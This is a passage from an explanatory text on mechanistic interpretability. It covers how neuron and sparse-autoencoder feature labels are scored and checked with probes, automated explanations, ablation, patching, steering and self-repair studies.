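A probe, as in Harding's test for information, starts from a concept instead of a unit. The researcher has to choose a property and supply inputs labelled for it. If the probe is limited to one neuron, the researcher can search over neurons to find the best candidate for that property. Feucht and Bau describe work by Wes Gurnee and others that found single neurons in language models this way, for properties such as "this text is Python code".

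The result depends on which property the researcher thought to test. A large model might have separate neurons for capital letters in acronyms, in Python constants and in angry messages, and a probe for "all capitals" would only partly match each one.

A probe's apparent success also depends on how one scores it. In *Neural Networks and Denotation*, Allen (2021) trained a small network to predict which piece a human player would move in a given chess position, then tested whether probes could recover other facts about the position from the network's 384 hidden neurons. A linear probe for whether White was in check had an accuracy of 0.95. But White was in check in only 4.7% of positions, so a probe that always predicted "no" would have done just as well.

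The F1 score exposes this. It combines precision P, the share of "yes" answers that are right, with recall R, the share of true cases that get a "yes":

F1 = 2PR / (P + R).

The probe's F1 was 0.09. The linear probe did far better on whether White had more valuable pieces than Black, with an F1 of 0.86, which Allen counts as a success. However, White was ahead in 76% of the positions, so always answering "yes" would also give an F1 of 0.86 (precision 0.76, recall 1). Larger probes reached an accuracy of 0.81, which is better evidence that the activations carry the information but doesn't show that a linear probe can recover it.

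### Labels from a language model

People can't inspect hundreds of thousands of units by hand. Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, gave the job to GPT-4, which labelled about 300,000 neurons in GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters. Atkinson and Feucht (2024), in *Automated Interpretability*, summarise the procedure:

1. Run GPT-2 XL on 50,000 texts and keep the 20 that activate the neuron most.
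2. Show GPT-4 these texts, with the neuron's activation on each token (a word or part of a word), and ask for a short explanation.
3. Give the explanation to a second copy of GPT-4, the simulator, which has not seen the activations. Ask it to predict the neuron's activation on each token of some test texts.
4. Score the explanation by the correlation between the predicted and actual activations.

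If aᵢ is the actual activation on token i and sᵢ the simulated one, the correlation is the average of (aᵢ − μₐ)(sᵢ − μₛ) / (σₐσₛ), where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of each list. It is 1 if the predictions rise and fall in exact proportion to the activations, and near 0 if they are useless.

Most neurons are rarely active, so a few random test texts might contain no activations. Bills and colleagues therefore also used "top-and-random" scoring, in which half the test texts strongly activate the neuron. Even so, the average score in layer 10 was only 0.147. About 1,700 neurons, or 0.6% of the total, had explanations that scored at least 0.8.

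Simulation takes a lot of computation, so later projects often ask a language model an easier question. In *Sparse Transformer* (2026), GPT-4o-mini writes a description of a neuron and then uses it to decide which of 20 new texts activate the neuron. Ten of them do, selected to favour strong activations, so guessing would give an accuracy of 0.5. The average accuracy over 100 neurons was 0.866 in a network designed to keep most neurons inactive and 0.565 in a small ordinary one.

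### Are the best labels right?

In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) tested 300 of GPT-4's most successful labels, chosen at random from those with scores of at least 0.8. They read each label strictly, as a claim that the neuron's activation is above zero on every input that fits the label and on no other input.

Huang and colleagues tested each label on two sets of sentences. For one set, GPT-3.5 listed 20 words or phrases that fitted the label and put each in a sentence. For the other, they searched a large body of text for passages that activated the neuron, and GPT-3.5 judged whether the activating words fitted the label. In a manual check, more than 95% of the sentences were valid.

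Precision here is the share of inputs fitting the label that activate the neuron, and it averaged 0.64. Recall is the share of activating inputs that fit the label, and it averaged 0.50. The F1 was 0.56. So about a third of the inputs that fit a label didn't activate the neuron, and half of the inputs that did activate it didn't fit the label. For example, a neuron labelled "days of the week" was inactive on "Thursday" in one sentence but active in another about Philadelphia and the Declaration of Independence. A neuron supposedly for the names of scientists and artists was active on Einstein but not on Stephen Hawking.

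These labels were still much better than randomly assigned labels, which had an F1 of zero. The strict reading also counts a faint activation on an unrelated word as an error. Someone defending a label might care only about strong activations, but a missing response to "Thursday" would still be an error.

The original scores didn't help to pick out the good labels. Their correlation with F1 was −0.1, so a score of 0.95 is no reason to prefer a label to one that scored 0.82. But all 300 scores were between 0.8 and 1, and a narrow range tends to hide any relationship, so the score may still help to tell a terrible label from a decent one.

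### Why ten texts rarely expose an error

Huang and colleagues explain the mismatch using the example of a neuron that activates only on "2000" but is labeled "years 2000 and 2001". The neuron never activates on "2001", so the label has a precision of 0.5 on a test with equal numbers of both years.

The original score came from ten texts, five with strong activations and five random ones. The five strong ones all contain "2000", and the simulator gets them right. The mistake can show up only if one of the random texts contains "2001". If a share p of all texts contain it, the probability of this is

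1 − (1 − p)⁵ ≈ 5p.

Suppose that one text in a thousand contains "2001". The random sample then has about a 0.5% chance of including at least one such text, so the wrong label gets a perfect score 199 times out of 200. Raising that chance to 95% would require about 3,000 random texts.

Finding one might not be enough either. Suppose we count each text once, as active or inactive, and one of the five random texts contains "2001". The simulator then gets nine of the ten texts right, and the correlation is 0.82. The label would still be in the group that Huang and colleagues sampled from.

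The remedy is to test the label where it is most likely to fail. Someone who suspects that the neuron responds only to "2000" can write ten sentences containing "2001" and see whether it activates. Huang and colleagues therefore generated inputs from the label instead of waiting for them to occur.

### Scores that can't detect a bad label

Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, show that this problem affects many other ways of scoring labels. They point out that nearly all of these methods compare the unit's activation on each input with a record of whether the labelled concept is present in that input. The record can come from human raters, an existing dataset or a language model. The methods differ mainly in the formula they use for the comparison, and the paper fits 19 existing methods into this framework.

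The first example has six images: two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. A unit is active on the dogs and the cat, so "pet" is the correct label.

| Label | Recall | Precision | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
| pet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Recall is the same for "pet" and "animal", because every image that activates the unit shows an animal, and precision is the same for "pet" and "dog". Only IoU gives the correct label, "pet", a higher score than both alternatives.

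Showing raters a unit's top activations and asking whether a label fits measures the label's recall. The raters never see inputs that fit the label but leave the unit inactive, such as a picture of a bear that doesn't activate a unit labeled "animal". Making a label vaguer therefore never lowers its score, and "picture" would score perfectly because it fits every image.

Oikarinen and colleagues turned the example into two checks on the formulas. Both start with a unit and its correct label. In the missing labels test, they delete about half of the label's positive cases at random, which makes the label too narrow. In the extra labels test, they add random inputs to the label's positive cases until there are about twice as many, which makes it too broad. A sound formula should score the altered label lower than the correct one.

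Of 18 formulas, only F1, IoU, ordinary correlation, cosine similarity and the area under the precision-recall curve clearly passed both tests. Recall never detected the extra labels. Precision often failed to detect the missing ones, and accuracy did badly on both tests. Correlation passed when the test inputs were a fair sample, but failed the extra labels test with top-and-random sampling.

Most failures occur because units are rarely active. Suppose a unit is active on 10 inputs out of 10,000, and a label fits those 10 and 10 others. The label is twice as broad as it should be, yet its accuracy is 0.999 because it correctly excludes nearly all the inputs on which the unit is inactive. Its F1 is 0.67 and its correlation is 0.71. Top-and-random sampling hides the problem by leaving out almost all the inputs on which the label is wrong.

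The effect also appears with real features. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) recalculated its scores on random texts alone. These were significantly lower than its top-and-random scores, although its features still did better than the alternatives.

Paying people to check a label against a fair sample is expensive. In *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025) estimate that having three people judge every image in their dataset would cost about $600 for one label on one neuron. Their raters were also wrong about 13% of the time, so for a concept that appears in one image out of a thousand, they would report more than a hundred false sightings for each real one. The researchers cut the cost of their study from $108,000 to $720 by choosing the most informative images and correcting statistically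 for the raters' mistakes.

Another approach is to let a language model design the tests. Atkinson and Feucht describe MAIA, a system in which GPT-4V proposes images, generates or edits them, looks at how a unit responds, and decides what to try next. For example, it could compare dogs with bears to test whether a unit responds to pets or to animals in general. But images generated from a label show only whether things that fit the label activate the unit, not what else does, so they tend to favour labels that are too narrow.

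### Labels that change with the dataset

The choice of inputs affects the label as well as its score. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) examined neuron 221 in the last layer of the language model BERT. The Quora questions that activated it most were about the meaning of songs. The top Wikipedia passages were sentences that began with a date and described events, and the top passages from a collection of novels described someone taking an object out of a pocket or briefcase. A researcher with only one of these datasets would have had a clear and convincing label.

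Other neurons behaved like neuron 221. Two annotators looked for patterns in sets of ten sentences. Both found a pattern in 80% of the sets containing the sentences that most activated a neuron, compared with 14% of random sets. But each neuron had an average of 2.5 different patterns across four datasets. Patterns appeared just as often for random directions in activation space as for neurons.

Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute this mainly to how BERT arranges sentences in activation space. Similar sentences lie close together, and each dataset occupies its own region. The sentences furthest in any given direction are therefore likely to be close to each other, so they tend to have something in common whether or not the direction means anything.

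Some patterns held across datasets. Bolukbasi and colleagues checked whether particular words became steadily more or less common as a neuron's activation rose. In any one dataset, 23% to 30% of neuron-word pairs showed such a trend, but only 1.9% showed it in all four. About 1.7% would be expected by chance in a single dataset and almost none in all four, so a few of these trends are probably real.

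A more varied dataset should help. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) used text from many sources to study neurons that promote a particular next word, and each neuron's top examples came from at least two sources. The paper notes that a neuron could still mislead researchers if its strongest activations occurred in only one kind of text.

### Coffee and coffins

Sparse autoencoder (SAE) features have the same problem, even when newer models write the labels. Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026), in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, examined features from the language model Llama 3.1 8B, labelled by OpenAI's o4-mini. One feature labelled "references to coffee" was active on coffee but also on "coffin", because it responded to the token "coff". Similarly, a feature labelled as being about Morocco was active on "morsel" and "morals".

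If most of the text that activates the first feature is about coffee, the top examples will suggest coffee, and a handful of random texts is unlikely to mention a coffin. The label "coffee" is then too narrow, the reverse of the "2000 and 2001" case. A test that only generated sentences about coffee would miss the error, so Huang and colleagues also searched for whatever activates the neuron.

Other labels left out the context a feature needed to activate. A feature labelled "references to drinks, particularly wine and coffee" was inactive on the word "coffee" by itself, but active after "cup of", even in "cup of poison". Another feature, labelled as referring to climate change, was active on more than 96% of all tokens.

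Five features in Llama's layer 18 had labels about coffee, such as "references to cafés and coffee culture". Ronge and colleagues chose ten terms to suit each label and measured how strongly every feature responded to them. Only two of the five sets of terms drew the strongest response from the intended feature, so comparing the labels showed little about how the features differed.

Ronge and colleagues also found labels that worked well, including one for expressions of regret and sadness and another for phrases like "would have". They chose their examples by hand, so the study doesn't show how common bad labels are. But the failures were easy to find with a few well-chosen words, and scoring the labels on typical text would probably have missed several of these failures.

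### Good labels for a network that has learned nothing

A label that passes all these tests may still describe something the network never learned. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on language models from the Pythia family and on copies of those models with random weights. They used a language model to label 100 features from each SAE. To score a label, they marked words in some texts and had the language model judge, using the label, whether those were the words that activated the feature.

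Trained and random networks had similar scores in the larger models, but the gap was wider in the smallest ones. In a control, a trained model received fresh random noise in place of each word, so the same word had a different input each time it appeared. Scores fell almost to chance.

This is because a network with random weights still processes the same word consistently. In one random network, a feature was active on the word "small", and another on "tasks". Such features are easy to label. Heap and colleagues measured how many different words activated each feature. In the trained model, but not in the random ones, features in later layers responded to a wider range of words. Only the trained model had features that responded to many different words and still had accurate labels.

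The scores are accurate for what they measure. The random network's feature is active on "small", and a label saying so is true. But the label isn't evidence that training gave the network a concept of size, or that the network uses the word. Heap and colleagues recommend comparing every score with one from a random network.

### Vague labels

All these tests require deciding which inputs fit the label, and the label's wording is often too vague for that. Huang and colleagues found "related to" in more than 30% of GPT-4's explanations. One explanation was "mentions of pizza and related food items", which could include the ingredients of pizza, all Italian food, or both.

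Suppose a unit is active on "pizza" and "mozzarella" but not on "lasagne" or "risotto". If the unit's label means pizza and its ingredients, the label's precision on these four words is 1. If the label means Italian food, its precision is 0.5. The unit's behaviour is the same in both cases, and someone who wants to defend the label can choose the reading after seeing the results.

Labels that name a general category and then a specific case are just as awkward. For example, "sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods" leaves unclear whether a question mark should activate the neuron. Huang and colleagues left ambiguous sentences out of their tests, so their figures exclude the cases where vagueness does the most harm.

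One proposal is to write labels in something more exact, such as a programming language. This would work well for the token "coff" but badly for regret, because the concept itself is partly vague. It is easier to list some borderline cases before running the test and state whether each should activate the unit. The label can stay in ordinary English as long as its author has said what would count against it.

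### What an activation record can establish

Observation can establish how closely a unit's activity follows a condition P over a stated range of inputs, if the label is precise and the inputs are well chosen. It can also rule out rivals to P, but only those that differ from P somewhere in that range. For example, sentences about coffins can distinguish the label "coffee" from the label "the token 'coff'", but Quora questions alone could not have distinguished the three labels for neuron 221.

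Even a clear mismatch doesn't solve the disjunction problem, since someone could still say that the coffee feature means coffee and activates on coffins by mistake. The record can show only that "coff" predicts the feature's activity better than coffee does.

A record of which inputs activate a unit contains nothing about what happens after the unit becomes active. In Geiger and colleagues' two-neuron network, for example, only an intervention revealed that the label for H₁ was wrong.

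## Intervention: what changes when a unit is changed

Researchers find out what a unit's activity does by changing it and observing the output. Ablation removes the unit's contribution, usually by setting its activation to zero. Some experimenters instead use the unit's average activation (mean ablation) or its activation on an unrelated input (resample ablation), because later layers may never receive a zero in normal operation. Patching, which includes interchange interventions, copies the unit's activation on one chosen input into the network's run on another. Steering raises or lowers the activation, often far beyond its normal range, to push the output towards or away from a particular result.

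The same techniques work on directions and learned features. If a sparse autoencoder (SAE) feature has activation z and direction d, it contributes zd to the SAE's reconstruction of the network's activations. An experimenter ablates the feature by subtracting zd from the network's activations and steers with it by adding a multiple of d.

### Three interventions on one neuron

Ablation shows whether the network's behaviour depends on a unit, patching shows whether the unit carries a difference between two inputs, and steering shows what the unit can make the network do. The results can support different conclusions about the same unit. In Geiger and colleagues' two-neuron network, which computes "x₁ and x₂", the activation record of H₁ suggests the label "the first input is 1". The table shows the network's answer after each intervention on H₁.

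| Input | No change | Ablation (H₁ = 0) | Steering (H₁ = 1.34) | Patching from (1, 1) (H₁ = 0.60) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | false | false | false | false |
| (0, 1) | false | false | true | false |
| (1, 0) | false | false | false | false |
| (1, 1) | true | false | true | true |

If the label were right, ablating H₁ would have the same effect as turning the first input off, and it does on all four inputs. Steering H₁ to 1.34 would have the same effect as turning the first input on, and it does too. Only patching reveals the error, because on (0, 1) it should have changed the answer to "true" but didn't. Steering didn't reveal the error because 1.34 is higher than any value H₁ reaches without intervention.

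### Why correlations don't determine effects

Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, prove that in general we can't infer a unit's effect from its activation record. Suppose that two units always have the same activation, and that the network's output always equals that activation. The output might be a copy of the first unit, a copy of the second, or their average. We can't tell which from ordinary inputs, because the units never differ. But ablating the first unit would reduce the output to zero in the first case, leave it unchanged in the second, and halve it in the third.

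Ordinary inputs show how the output depends on the activations only for the combinations of activations that actually occur. An intervention can produce other combinations, and two networks that agree on every ordinary input can disagree on those combinations. The same ablation could therefore raise the output in one network and lower it in the other, even though every correlation on ordinary inputs is the same in both.

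In an example from Guo and colleagues, Google's language model Gemma 2 continues "In Turkey, people commonly speak" with "Turkish" 35% of the time. A statistical method ranked SAE features by how closely their activity was related to the answer. Ablating the top feature barely changed the probability of "Turkish", while ablating the feature ranked 23rd raised it to 40%. They chose this example after seeing the results, but the pattern held more widely. Across four pairs of models and SAEs, a linear probe correctly predicted whether an ablation would raise or lower the output in only 17% to 35% of cases. The probe read only the last position in the prompt, so it predicted no change for features active only at earlier positions, which may be why it did worse than guessing.

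A gradient measures how fast the output changes as each activation changes, so multiplying it by the planned change estimates the effect of an intervention. These estimates got the direction right in 91% to 97% of cases. This method takes much less compute than running every intervention, but it requires access to the network's weights.

### Testing GPT-4's labels

Huang and colleagues found that the labels GPT-4 wrote for neurons in GPT-2 XL did poorly when compared with activations, and worse when tested with interventions. Their example of an intervention uses prompts of the form "The year after Y is", which a model should complete with Y + 1. Suppose a neuron's label is "years". The experimenter runs the model on "The year after 2023 is", but sets the neuron to the value it has when the year is 2000. If the neuron carries the year, the model should output 2001. If the model still outputs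 2024, the neuron doesn't carry the year, at least in this task.

The main experiments covered labels about numbers, verbs, times and locations, which account for about 80,000 neurons. The tasks included converting miles to kilometres, comparing two years, putting a verb into the past tense and naming a country's capital. Huang and colleagues mostly patched many neurons at once, because concepts in a language model are usually spread over many neurons. They chose the sets in three ways:

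- by label, starting with the neurons whose labels about the concept had the highest GPT-4 scores
- by activation, starting with the neurons that were most active on words for the concept and least active on other words
- at random

They varied the size of the set from 1% of the available neurons to all of them, and measured interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) at each size. Sets chosen by activation did far better than the others. Sets chosen by label did about as well as random sets on most tasks. Sets chosen by labels about numbers did better than random sets, but still much worse than those chosen by activation.

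So the labels would have been almost no help to someone who wanted to edit what the model does with verbs. Ranking neurons by their activations was more useful. In the first layer, the top 20% of neurons in that ranking produced 80% of the effect of patching the whole layer. This comparison somewhat favours the activations, because their ranking used words from the test inputs.

Even that set contains hundreds of neurons. Huang and colleagues found no task on which changing a single neuron changed the model's behaviour. This counts against labels that say one neuron represents "years" or "locations", but the test is strict. A neuron could make the right answer slightly more likely without changing which answer comes first. A neuron might also matter for a task nobody tried, although each failure makes this less plausible.

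### Describing a unit by its effects

Perhaps the labels failed because GPT-4 saw only what activated each neuron. Oikarinen and colleagues distinguish two functions that a label could describe. If h(x) is the unit's activation on input x, r(x) the activations of the other units in its layer, and g the rest of the network, the functions are:

- input-based: x → h(x)
- output-based: z → g(z, r(x))

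An input-based description of a unit specifies which inputs activate it, while an output-based description specifies how the output changes when an experimenter changes the unit's value z. This effect also depends on the input x, so the same change to a unit can have different effects in different contexts.

Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, tried two ways of writing output-based descriptions automatically. The first, VocabProj, takes the unit's direction v and calculates

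w = W_U · LayerNorm(v),

where W_U is the matrix that a language model uses to turn its final activations into a score for every token, and LayerNorm rescales v first. The highest entries of w show which tokens the unit would promote if it acted on the output directly. This requires no intervention, but it ignores everything between the unit and the output. The second method, TokenChange, fixes the unit at a high value on 32 random passages and records which tokens' scores change most. In both methods, a language model then turns the list of tokens into a description.

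Gur-Arieh and colleagues compared these with ordinary descriptions based on the strongest activations. In the input-based test, a language model wrote five sentences that should activate the unit and five that should not, and the description passed if the first five activated it more on average. In the output-based test, they steered the network separately with the unit and with two randomly chosen units, and a language model had to pick which of the three sets of texts matched the description, so guessing would be right a third of the time.

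For neurons in a Llama model, 86% of the activation-based descriptions passed the input-based test, as did 71% of VocabProj's and 74% of TokenChange's. The order reversed in the output-based test. For SAE features in Gemma 2's residual stream, the judge picked the right texts for 49% of the activation-based descriptions, 57% of VocabProj's and 55% of TokenChange's. Combining the methods usually did best on both tests. None of the output scores is very high, and the input-based test is lenient because a description could pass it while fitting only some of what activates the unit.

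Output-based descriptions also helped to find inputs that activate features. Some SAE features seem dead because nothing in a large collection of text activates them. Gur-Arieh and colleagues wrote prompts using the tokens that such features promote or suppress, and activated 62% of the dead features in the residual stream. Often one such token after the beginning-of-text marker was enough.

### Features that respond and features that produce

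The two descriptions often differ because some features mainly detect a concept and others mainly produce it. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) call these input features and output features in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, and score each feature on both roles. They start with the 20 tokens that a feature most promotes according to a projection like VocabProj. The input score is the share of the feature's top-activating tokens that are also on this list.

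Arad and colleagues measure a feature's output score by steering. They run the model on the neutral prompt "In my experience," and find the token on the list that the model ranks highest as the next word. They then calculate (1 − r/V)p, where r is the token's rank, p is its probability, and V is the number of tokens in the vocabulary. The output score is how much this value rises when they strongly amplify the feature.

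A feature in layer 8 of Gemma 2 had an input score of 0.82, because it was active on words like "primary", which was also on its list. Its output score was almost zero. Moderate steering had no clear effect on stories that began "She saw a", and strong steering made the model repeat "school", as if the previous word had been "primary". A feature in layer 22 had an input score of zero and an output score of 0.81. Steering with it produced a fairly natural sentence about a girl whose hair was a mess.

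Arad and colleagues calculated both scores for 100 features in every layer of two Gemma 2 models. Features in the first half of each model tended to have high input scores and output scores near zero, while features in the last third showed the opposite pattern. Few features scored highly on both. Features in the middle layers tended to score low on both, but they may still affect the model. Both scores depend on the list of promoted tokens, so a feature that mainly affects other features could easily score zero.

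Selecting features by output score can improve steering. On a benchmark that rates steered text for concept, fluency and relevance, Arad and colleagues kept only features with an output score of at least 0.1 and got average ratings of 0.55 in layer 20 and 0.47 in layer 31. They describe this as a two- to threefold improvement over an earlier study, which reported 0.19 and 0.14 for SAE features. But when they repeated the experiment without the filter, they got 0.29 and 0.39, so the filter itself raised the rating by about 90% in layer 20 and 20% in layer 31. Asking the model to write about the concept scored higher, at about 1.07.

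### When the two descriptions disagree

The two descriptions often differ. Gur-Arieh and colleagues examined 100 SAE features by hand, using descriptions that had passed both tests, and found the input and output descriptions similar for 41% of them. For 23%, the output description was a more general version of the input description. For another 23%, the two described different aspects that made sense together, and for 13% they had no clear relation. In *From Input to Output*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) used an AI agent to write input and output descriptions of features. The two were not equivalent for 71% of the features with reliable descriptions.

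Liu and colleagues illustrate this with a feature that is active on words about cats and promotes words like "cute" and "lovely". They argue that calling it a cat feature or a cuteness feature would leave out half of what it does, and they propose a third description that explains how the two are connected. Oikarinen and colleagues also think an ideal explanation would cover both functions, possibly with separate descriptions.

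This is good advice for describing a unit, but it doesn't settle what the unit means. One of Arad and colleagues' features is active on "contact", and steering with it makes the model write "lenses" over and over. If the feature's meaning has to be a concept, we must choose between contact and lenses. If it can be a proposition, we can say the feature means that the current word is "contact". We would then expect steering with it to make "lenses" more likely, because the model predicts the next word.

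When a unit's two descriptions differ, we should look for a proposition P that fits both. P should usually be true when the unit is active, and the unit's effect should be appropriate if P is true. This is close to Harding's requirement that a system use information in a way that fits its content.

An inventive person can connect almost any two descriptions, so a proposed P should predict something new. If the "contact" feature carries the current word, steering with it should also promote other words that often follow "contact", such as "details". If it promotes only "lenses", then "this is the start of 'contact lenses'" would be a better description. Where no proposition passes such a test, as may be true of many in the 13%, we can report what activates the unit and what it promotes, but we have no basis for assigning it a single meaning.

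### Are selective units important?

Researchers studying image classifiers had an earlier dispute about whether units that respond to recognisable things matter to the network. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, measured how strongly each unit favours one class of image with

selectivity = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest),

where μ_max is the unit's average activation on its favourite class and μ_rest is its average on all the others. The result is 0 if the unit responds equally to every class and 1 if it responds to only one. They then ablated units one at a time and measured the damage.

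Selectivity was a poor guide to importance. In a network trained on handwritten digits, the correlation between a unit's selectivity and the damage from ablating it was only 0.095. In a network trained on small photographs, it was −0.428, so ablating the more selective units tended to do less harm. Morcos and colleagues suggested that a network may not need selective units to perform well.

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, replied that the damage falls on particular classes and barely shows in overall accuracy. They ablated a unit that responds to beds in a network that sorts photographs into 365 kinds of place. Overall accuracy fell from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy on youth hostels fell by 23 percentage points and on bedrooms by 15. With 365 equally common classes, a 23-point loss on one class lowers overall accuracy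 by only 0.06 points. They confirmed that a unit's selectivity doesn't predict the overall damage from ablating it, but found that it does predict the damage to the worst-affected class.

Damage to particular classes is the more relevant measure for a claim about meaning. If a unit means that a bed is present, removing it should make the network worse at recognizing bedrooms without affecting how well it recognizes beaches.

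Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, extended this to groups of units, using labels from a version of Network Dissection. In a classifier's last convolutional layer, the four units whose removal most impaired recognition of ski resorts had labels for snow, mountains, houses and trees. Accuracy at telling ski resorts from other scenes fell from 81.4% to 64.0% when these four of the layer's 512 units were removed. Removing the 20 most important units reduced it to 53.5%, where guessing would give 50%, but reduced accuracy over all the classes by less than one percentage point. With only those 20 units left in the layer, accuracy on ski resorts was still 77.7%.

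The experimenters chose these units for the damage they caused and then looked at the labels. A stronger test is to choose units by their labels and check whether changing them has the expected effect. Bau and colleagues did this with a network that generates pictures of churches. Removing the 20 units that best matched trees eliminated 53% of the tree pixels, and the network filled in the parts of buildings that the trees had hidden. Activating 20 door units added doors to walls, in a size and style that suited the building, but almost never to trees or the sky.

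Unlike most of GPT-4's labels for GPT-2 XL, these labels predicted effects, but only for groups of units. With 20 tree units removed, nearly half of the tree pixels remained, so other units must also help draw trees. The door experiment shows why an output-based description has to mention context, since "produces a door" is false when the unit is active in the sky.

Later studies criticised ablation, which both sides had relied on. *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020) points out that if several units do the same job, ablating one of them can make it look unimportant. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) adds that ablation removes a unit from a network that has already learned to work with it, so it can't show whether the network needed to learn selective units. Testing that requires discouraging selectivity during training. *On the special role of class-selective neurons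 in early training* (2023) found that doing so early in training impairs learning. Selective units might therefore help a network learn even if the finished network could do without some of them.

### Causal relevance and causal role

An ablation that ruins a network's performance shows that the unit matters, but it may not show what the unit does. *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026) studied models that control robots, and ranked SAE features by how well their activity matched particular events in a task. Zeroing a few of the highest-ranked features lowered the robots' success rate by 81 to 96 percentage points, compared with at most 23 for random features. But the success rate fell almost as much on tasks that the features weren't supposed to be about. The features probably contribute to something that all the tasks require, which their event labels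 don't describe.

Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, call this the difference between causal relevance and causal role. A unit is causally relevant if changing it changes the behaviour. Its causal role is the job it does in the computation, and several possible roles can fit the same change. This distinction is one of their five principles for reasoning about networks. Under the other four, researchers should treat the choice of unit as a hypothesis, separate information a network represents from information it uses, find out how the parts depend on each other, and check what stays the same across conditions and networks.

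Suddenly silencing a certain brain region in zebra finches disrupts their song at once, which suggests that they need the region to sing. But after permanent damage to the same region, the birds recover their song. The sudden silencing seems to have disturbed other regions that normally receive its signals. Similarly, ablating a unit can impair a network because later layers receive an unfamiliar input, rather than because they lack the information the unit carried.

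A network can also hide a unit's importance by compensating for its loss. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, studied this with attention heads, the components of a transformer that move information between positions in the text. A head puts out many numbers, so it is larger than a unit, but the problem is the same. Part of a head's output goes straight into the model's score for the next token, and Rushing and Nanda call this part its direct effect. If nothing else changed, ablating a head with a direct effect of 0.5 on the correct token would lower that token's score by 0.5. If the score falls by only 0.2, other components have made up the remaining 0.3. In general,

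self-repair = (change in the score) − (change in the head's direct effect),

which here is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

In tests on ordinary text, many later-layer heads in several families of language models showed self-repair, but the amount varied greatly from one token to the next. Sometimes the correct token's score even rose after an ablation. Multiplying every result by a fixed factor therefore would not correct for self-repair.

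Some self-repair doesn't involve any component taking over the head's job. Before a model calculates its final scores, LayerNorm divides the activations by a number S that is proportional to their overall size. Removing a head that agrees with the others makes the total smaller, so S falls to a new value S′ and everything else counts for more. If s is the original score and the only other change is in the head's direct effect, ΔDE, the score changes by

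(S/S′ − 1)s + (S/S′)ΔDE.

If s is 15, S/S′ is 1.02 and the head's direct effect falls from 0.5 to zero, the change is 0.02 × 15 − 1.02 × 0.5 = −0.21, so a 2% change in scale offsets more than half of the loss. Rushing and Nanda estimate that LayerNorm may be responsible for about 30% of self-repair.

Other self-repair comes from components that normally make a prediction less likely. When GPT-2 small must name who received something, three heads copy the right name into the answer. *Copy Suppression* (2023) found that two later heads usually suppress such copied names. When an experimenter ablates the copying heads, the later heads have less to suppress, which explains 39% of the self-repair.

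An ablation with no effect is therefore weak evidence that a unit has no role. The setup of an intervention can also produce a false negative. In a check on a toy model, *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) steered a feature that pointed the opposite way from the thing it matched. Steering pushed the output below zero, where a ReLU set it to zero, so the measured effect was exactly 0.

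Hu and colleagues recommend saying in advance what operation a component performs, and working out which later quantities should change, where, and which should stay the same. Zhou and colleagues' units do fairly well by this standard. For example, ablating a unit that responds to waterfalls mainly damaged the recognition of waterfalls, fountains and hot springs. The robot features fail because their labels predict a difference between tasks, and no such difference appeared. The output also has to stay intelligible, since we learn little about a particular unit if ablating it makes the model produce nonsense. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026), which required a model to answer "True" or "False", interpreted an intervention only if the model still gave one of those answers.

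### How far the results generalise

Even a well-designed intervention covers only certain prompts and certain changes. Joshi and colleagues argue that a claim about a network generalises only as far as its causal evidence allows, and they sort the evidence by the computer scientist Judea Pearl's "ladder" of causal questions. They apply it to a language model that refuses harmful requests:

1. **Association.** Do certain activations go with refusal? If so, we can predict refusal from them, but we can't yet say that the model uses them to decide.
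2. **Intervention.** Does setting those activations change how often the model refuses? If so, we can say that it does for the kinds of prompt tested, but not that this is the only mechanism or that it will work on new attempts to get round the refusals.
3. **Counterfactual.** On one particular prompt where the model complied, would a different activation have made it refuse?

Evidence from one level doesn't establish a claim at a higher one. A steering vector that makes a model more polite lets its user control politeness, but the model might normally produce polite text in some other way. Similarly, if patching one unit is enough to change an answer, patching other units might be enough too, and the model might give the same answer without that unit.

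Joshi and colleagues checked 186 claims in 50 interpretability papers and judged that about half could be read as stronger than the evidence, often because of the verb. A paper might show that a probe can predict a concept and then say that the model "encodes" it, which many readers take as a causal claim. The estimate of half depends on how one reads such verbs, and Joshi and colleagues accept that some of them are just conventions of the field.

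Their third level is less of an obstacle for neural networks than for most of science. A doctor can't both give a patient a drug and withhold it, but an experimenter can run the same network on the same prompt twice and change one activation the second time. Anyone can then check the answer to the counterfactual question for that prompt and that change. But the experiment can't show whether changing the activation amounts to changing the concept. We might know that the model would have refused a request if a unit's value had been 5, without knowing whether it would have refused because it represented the request as harmful.

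Some researchers think this asks for too much. They would judge a method by a practical test, such as whether it makes a model safer on some task. Joshi and colleagues reply that success on the test is useful elsewhere only if it rules out explanations that would work on the test and fail in practice. For a label on a unit, this means testing the label on prompts where a rival label predicts a different effect, which is much more informative than adding ten prompts like those already tried.

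### Rivals with the same effects

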